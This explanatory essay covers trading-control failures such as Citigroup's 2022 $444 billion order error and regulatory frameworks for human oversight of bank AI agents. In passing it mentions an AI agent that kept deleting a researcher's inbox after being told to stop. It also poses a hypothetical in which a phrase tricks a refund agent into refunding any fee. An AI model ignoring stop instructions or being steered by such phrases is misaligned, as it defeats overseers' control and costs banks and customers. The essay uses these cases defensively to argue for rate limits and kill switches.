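The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how a trader's mistake passed through several layers of control. The authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises banks and large investment firms. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the dollar value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the trader created a basket of orders worth $444 billion.

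The trader did check the order's size, but in a field that normally showed its value. Because a data feed was down, the system had substituted a price of −1, and the field showed −58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value. The combination was unlucky, but it illustrates how someone can check a figure and still confirm an error.

At 8:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which stop an order and which a trader can't override. The rest were soft blocks, which a trader can dismiss. The trader dismissed them all, and would not have had to read the list first. One soft block was supposed to flag any basket above $100 million, but its message was at the bottom of the list and said only that the system lacked the market data to calculate the total.

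| Stage | Value of the sell orders |
|---|---|
| What the trader intended | $58 million |
| What the trader entered | $444 billion |
| What passed the hard blocks | $196 billion |
| What remained after the trading algorithm suspended 242 orders | about $33 billion |
| What Citigroup sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The FCA, Britain's conduct regulator, puts the third figure at $189 billion. On either figure, automatic controls stopped most of the basket, and human monitors stopped none of it. Within seconds, 284 further alerts reached a monitoring screen. The team that normally watched it was on leave, and the person covering did not pass the alerts on. Staff on that person's desk searched newswires to find out why prices were falling, unaware that their own firm was selling. A separate risk team's software filtered out nearly all the alerts it received. That team emailed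 the desk at 9:31, 20 minutes after the orders had ended.

The trader found the mistake at 9:07 while checking a colleague's booking on another system. That system should have shown a positive position of about $1.1 billion, but it showed a negative one of $800 million that was growing fast. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the orders at 9:10:30. At the average pace of selling, those three and a half minutes added roughly $350 million in sales. A separate measure of the firm's total position helped the trader find the mistake because it did not depend on the field that had gone wrong.

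Soft blocks suit orders that are unusual but often legitimate, while hard blocks suit orders that nobody at the firm could sensibly want to send. A hard limit of $5 billion on the whole basket would have stopped this order and still allowed one more than 80 times the intended size. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on basket value for about nine years, but the London desk had none. London did have a hard limit of $2 billion for each stock in a basket, but this basket passed because its average order was worth about $1.3 billion. Citigroup later cut that limit to $250 million.

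Better soft blocks might also have helped. The trader would have had to go through 40 screens to read every warning. A single message, "this basket is worth $444 billion", would have been more informative than all of them, and the trader could have typed in the expected total before seeing the actual one.

Hard limits also stop good orders, sometimes when markets are volatile and a firm most needs to trade. In March 2020, as the pandemic shook markets, Citigroup staff raised the algorithm's threshold for suspending an order from a 5% price movement to 15%. That was probably reasonable at the time, but nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the mistaken order two years later. A firm can avoid this by giving every loosened limit an expiry date.

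The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) together fined Citigroup's London trading company about £61.6 million. The PRA treated the failures as more serious because it had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018.

### What trading rules require

American brokers with direct access to the market have to follow SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted six months after the Flash Crash. They must have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, as well as erroneous orders, such as duplicates or those with an implausible size or price. They must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. Knight was the first firm to face enforcement under the rule. It paid $12 million to settle without admitting or denying the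 findings, according to the SEC (2013).

The EU's standards for algorithmic trading, in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, are more specific. A firm must limit the price, value and volume of its orders and the number of messages it sends. After a set number of repeated trades, its system must switch off until a designated person turns it back on. Knight's router lacked this kind of control. The firm must also be able to cancel any or all of its outstanding orders immediately, and its monitoring system must raise alerts within five seconds.

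The EU standards also allow a firm to submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function has to verify the exception, and a designated individual has to authorise it. This is much stricter than letting a trader dismiss a pop-up. It is also the opposite of the advice that banks should make overrides easy for loan officers, because overriding a trading limit removes a safeguard.

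Britain has kept similar rules since leaving the EU. Both Knight and Citigroup broke rules that were already in force. The rules let firms choose the level of most limits, so a firm can have the required limit but set it far too high. They also can't ensure that anyone acts on an alert, and Citigroup's alerts had no effect even though they appeared within seconds.

### From algorithms to agents

ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024) summarises a 2024 speech in which Michael Hsu, then acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the US regulator of national banks, used electronic trading as a guide to what banks might do with AI. In his account, people first use the technology as an input to their own decisions, then as a co-pilot, and finally as an agent that acts for them. Hsu thought the danger from weak controls rises steeply at each stage, and wanted banks to have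 controls and clear accountability in place before moving to the next.

Preset limits also work well for agents whose actions a bank can count. Suppose a bank's agent can refund account fees of up to $50, and customers discover a phrase that makes it refund any fee they mention. At one refund a second, the agent would give away $180,000 an hour. If the bank limits the agent to 200 refunds a day, the bank can lose at most $10,000 before somebody checks the next morning.

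Limits on amounts can't contain some other mistakes. If an agent tells 500 customers the wrong interest rate, each message looks ordinary, and every technical indicator may be normal. The bank has to restrict what the agent may say about rates, check a sample of its messages, and keep records that let it find everyone who received the wrong rate and send them a correction.

Stopping an agent also differs from stopping a trading system. An agent may keep going after someone types an instruction to stop, as one did while deleting a researcher's inbox. A dependable switch removes the agent's access to accounts and tools, so it works whatever the agent does. The bank must also know which tasks the agent left half finished. If the agent has taken money from one account but not yet paid it into another, stopping it leaves a customer short until a person completes or reverses the transfer.

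### What American examiners look for

The main American guidance on banks' models does not cover AI agents. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced guidance from 2011. The three federal bank regulators issued it jointly in April. It describes how banks should develop, test and monitor models, and endorses "effective challenge" by experts with the independence and standing to get a model changed. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers an ordinary statistical credit model, but a bank has to work out its own controls for an agent that acts on the model's score.

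The exclusion left a gap for the systems that have the most freedom to act. The regulators still expected banks to control these systems, since the same footnote refers banks to their general risk management. The OCC (2026) also said, when it issued its version, that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of these systems.

On 4 November 2026, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54), a framework for its examiners. The title uses the federal government's new name for artificial intelligence in general and does not refer to machines far cleverer than people. According to the National Law Review's description of the framework, a reviewer may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject, change, pause or halt an action. Large volumes of approvals, or monitoring that leaves too little time to step in, may undermine oversight. The framework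 also mentions narrow permissions, rate limits, automatic cut-offs, kill switches and tested fallbacks.

Checking for those four conditions would reveal many cases where oversight exists in name only. Citigroup's trader had authority and presumably expertise, but had the wrong information about the order. Knight's staff could see that something was wrong, but had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect. The list leaves out the reviewer's intentions, which Sterz and colleagues include in their conditions for effective oversight. A bonus for completed payments could distort those intentions.

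Examiners can place each use of AI in one of four tiers, from fully human-controlled tools that touch no sensitive data to critical systems with significant autonomy. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors for choosing a tier, including the consequences of a decision, whether it can be reversed and how autonomous the system is. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

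The seven factors do not include how often the system is wrong, although the framework mentions testing elsewhere. The tiers therefore share the weakness of other risk-based schemes. They direct human oversight to the most serious decisions without considering that a person may stop checking a system that is nearly always right.

The OCC also suggests describing an agent's limits in terms that a bank can test. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may answer questions about accounts and book appointments but may not waive fees or issue refunds. A bank can test this limit by trying to make the agent issue a refund, but it has no such test for "the agent will act responsibly". An examiner may treat an action outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. This is sensible because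 an agent that exceeds its authority without causing harm may cause harm the next time.

The OCC's framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) adds that departing from it is not enough for an examiner to issue a formal demand for correction. But existing law still applies. If an agent misstates a fee or sends a faulty order to an exchange, the bank or broker may break the same consumer protection or market access rules as if an employee had done it. Records of approvals and interventions can help show that people actually oversaw the agent, though a long list of approvals with no interventions may suggest that they did not.

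### Singapore, the EU and India

Singapore's guidelines of October 2026 go further than the American framework by addressing financial firms directly. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's draft of November 2025 proposed that firms rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it, and that boards and senior managers oversee the risk. The attention to reliance is welcome, since a firm can depend heavily on a system that is formally only advisory. Breaching the authority's guidelines is not an offence, but it can worsen the authority's assessment of a firm's risk.

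In November 2025, the European Banking Authority reported that it had found no significant contradictions between the EU's AI Act and existing banking law and saw no immediate need for new guidelines. For lending, banks therefore combine the AI Act's oversight duties with the rules they already follow. The AI Act does not list trading among its high-risk uses, so duties for trading still come mainly from the algorithmic-trading standards.

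In August 2025, a committee appointed by the Reserve Bank of India published recommendations that include two principles on human control: AI should support human decision-making but defer to human judgement, and the institution that uses a system should be accountable for the results. The first principle is clear for a loan decision that an officer can reconsider, but for a router that makes 1,500 trades a second, it makes sense only if people exercised their judgement earlier, when they set the router's limits.

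### Who answers inside the firm

A senior executive's signature does not guarantee that anyone understands the system. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate, relying on a report signed by eight senior employees. By mistake, the certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. More seriously, the reviews behind it had never covered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Everybody who signed believed that the controls were adequate. In terms of meaningful human control, Knight had people who accepted responsibility but were not in a position to understand what the system could do.

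A more useful certificate would state verified facts, such as the date of the last test of the stop switch, how many seconds it took, and any limits that the software displays but does not enforce. An executive who had to sign "the $2 million limit on this account does not stop orders" would probably have asked why.

The people who benefit from a system should also not be the ones who set its limits, because a trading desk that can raise its own limits will be tempted to do so whenever they constrain it. Any trained monitor should be able to stop the system without fear of blame for a false alarm, but restarting it should require a senior person who knows what caused the problem. Each shift needs a named monitor and a deputy who has practised the role. Citigroup had arranged cover for the holiday, but the alerts were still not escalated.

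A firm keeps this responsibility when it buys a system from someone else. In its guidance, the Federal Reserve expects banks to validate and monitor vendors' models even when the vendor keeps the code secret. According to the National Law Review, the OCC applies the same principle when a vendor's product depends on an AI model from a third company, with which the bank has no contract. The EU's trading standards leave a firm fully responsible for software it buys. Rule 15c3-5 requires a broker, with limited exceptions, to keep direct and exclusive control of its safeguards.

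Hsu thought that too much of the responsibility currently falls on the companies that use AI, and proposed sharing it as cloud computing firms do with their customers. He has a point. If a vendor changes a model without telling anyone, the bank has to answer for behaviour it could not foresee, like an operator in a moral crumple zone. But customers deal with the bank, and they can't be expected to work out which supplier caused a wrong payment. The bank should answer to them first and then recover its losses from the vendor.

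For that to be fair, the bank needs real power over the vendor's system. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* mentions contracts that cover advance notice of changes, responsibility for errors, and the right to monitor, restrict or end the use of a system. The bank should also be able to cut off a vendor's agent without going through the vendor. A small bank may lack the bargaining power to get such terms, but it can still give the agent fewer permissions.

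### Whether oversight of fast markets is an illusion

Someone could conclude from these cases that human oversight of fast markets does not really exist. No person can assess 1,500 trades a second, so monitors face what Bainbridge called an "impossible task". At Citigroup, the monitors noticed the falling prices but looked for the cause in the news. If regulators and customers are reassured by such monitors, they are relying on protection they do not have.

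People now exercise control at an earlier stage. They decided that Knight's account limit would not stop orders, that London would have no hard limit on baskets, and that the fund company's algorithm would disregard price. Different decisions would have prevented or greatly reduced the harm, and people had weeks or years to make them. If people judge that a firm should never sell $444 billion of shares in a morning, a hard limit on baskets can enforce that judgement faster than any human could.

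This reply is right about individual trades, but earlier control can also be an illusion. Knight's first review under Rule 15c3-5 mostly listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, so it could not reveal missing ones. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. The firm fixed that fault but didn't ask more broadly whether it could prevent erroneous orders. People who set rules also get less feedback than people who monitor trades, because a limit that is far too high looks like a good one until an order arrives that it should have blocked.

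There are also faults that no single firm can foresee. The Flash Crash arose from the way many firms' systems reacted to one another, and Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders made it worse but did not cause it. The crash could have happened even if every firm had stayed within its own limits. Only the exchange could pause all trading in the contract, so some control has to lie outside the firms.

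People can still be useful after trading starts. The Citigroup trader was slow compared with the algorithm, but the algorithm was spreading its sales over the day, and about $33 billion of orders could still have gone to market. Automatic controls had slowed the error enough for a person to intervene. Designers can do this deliberately by limiting how much a system may do in the time its monitors need to react.

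A firm can measure that time by sending a faulty order through a copy of its trading systems, on a day the monitors don't expect it, and recording how long they take to notice and stop it. Citigroup tested its systems one at a time, so it never saw how a bad order would travel through all of them. If the drill shows that monitors need ten minutes and the firm can afford $50 million of unwanted trades, the software should not let the system trade more than $5 million a minute without a person's approval. The same drill works for an agent that refunds fees or releases payments, and the firm should repeat it whenever the vendor changes the model.
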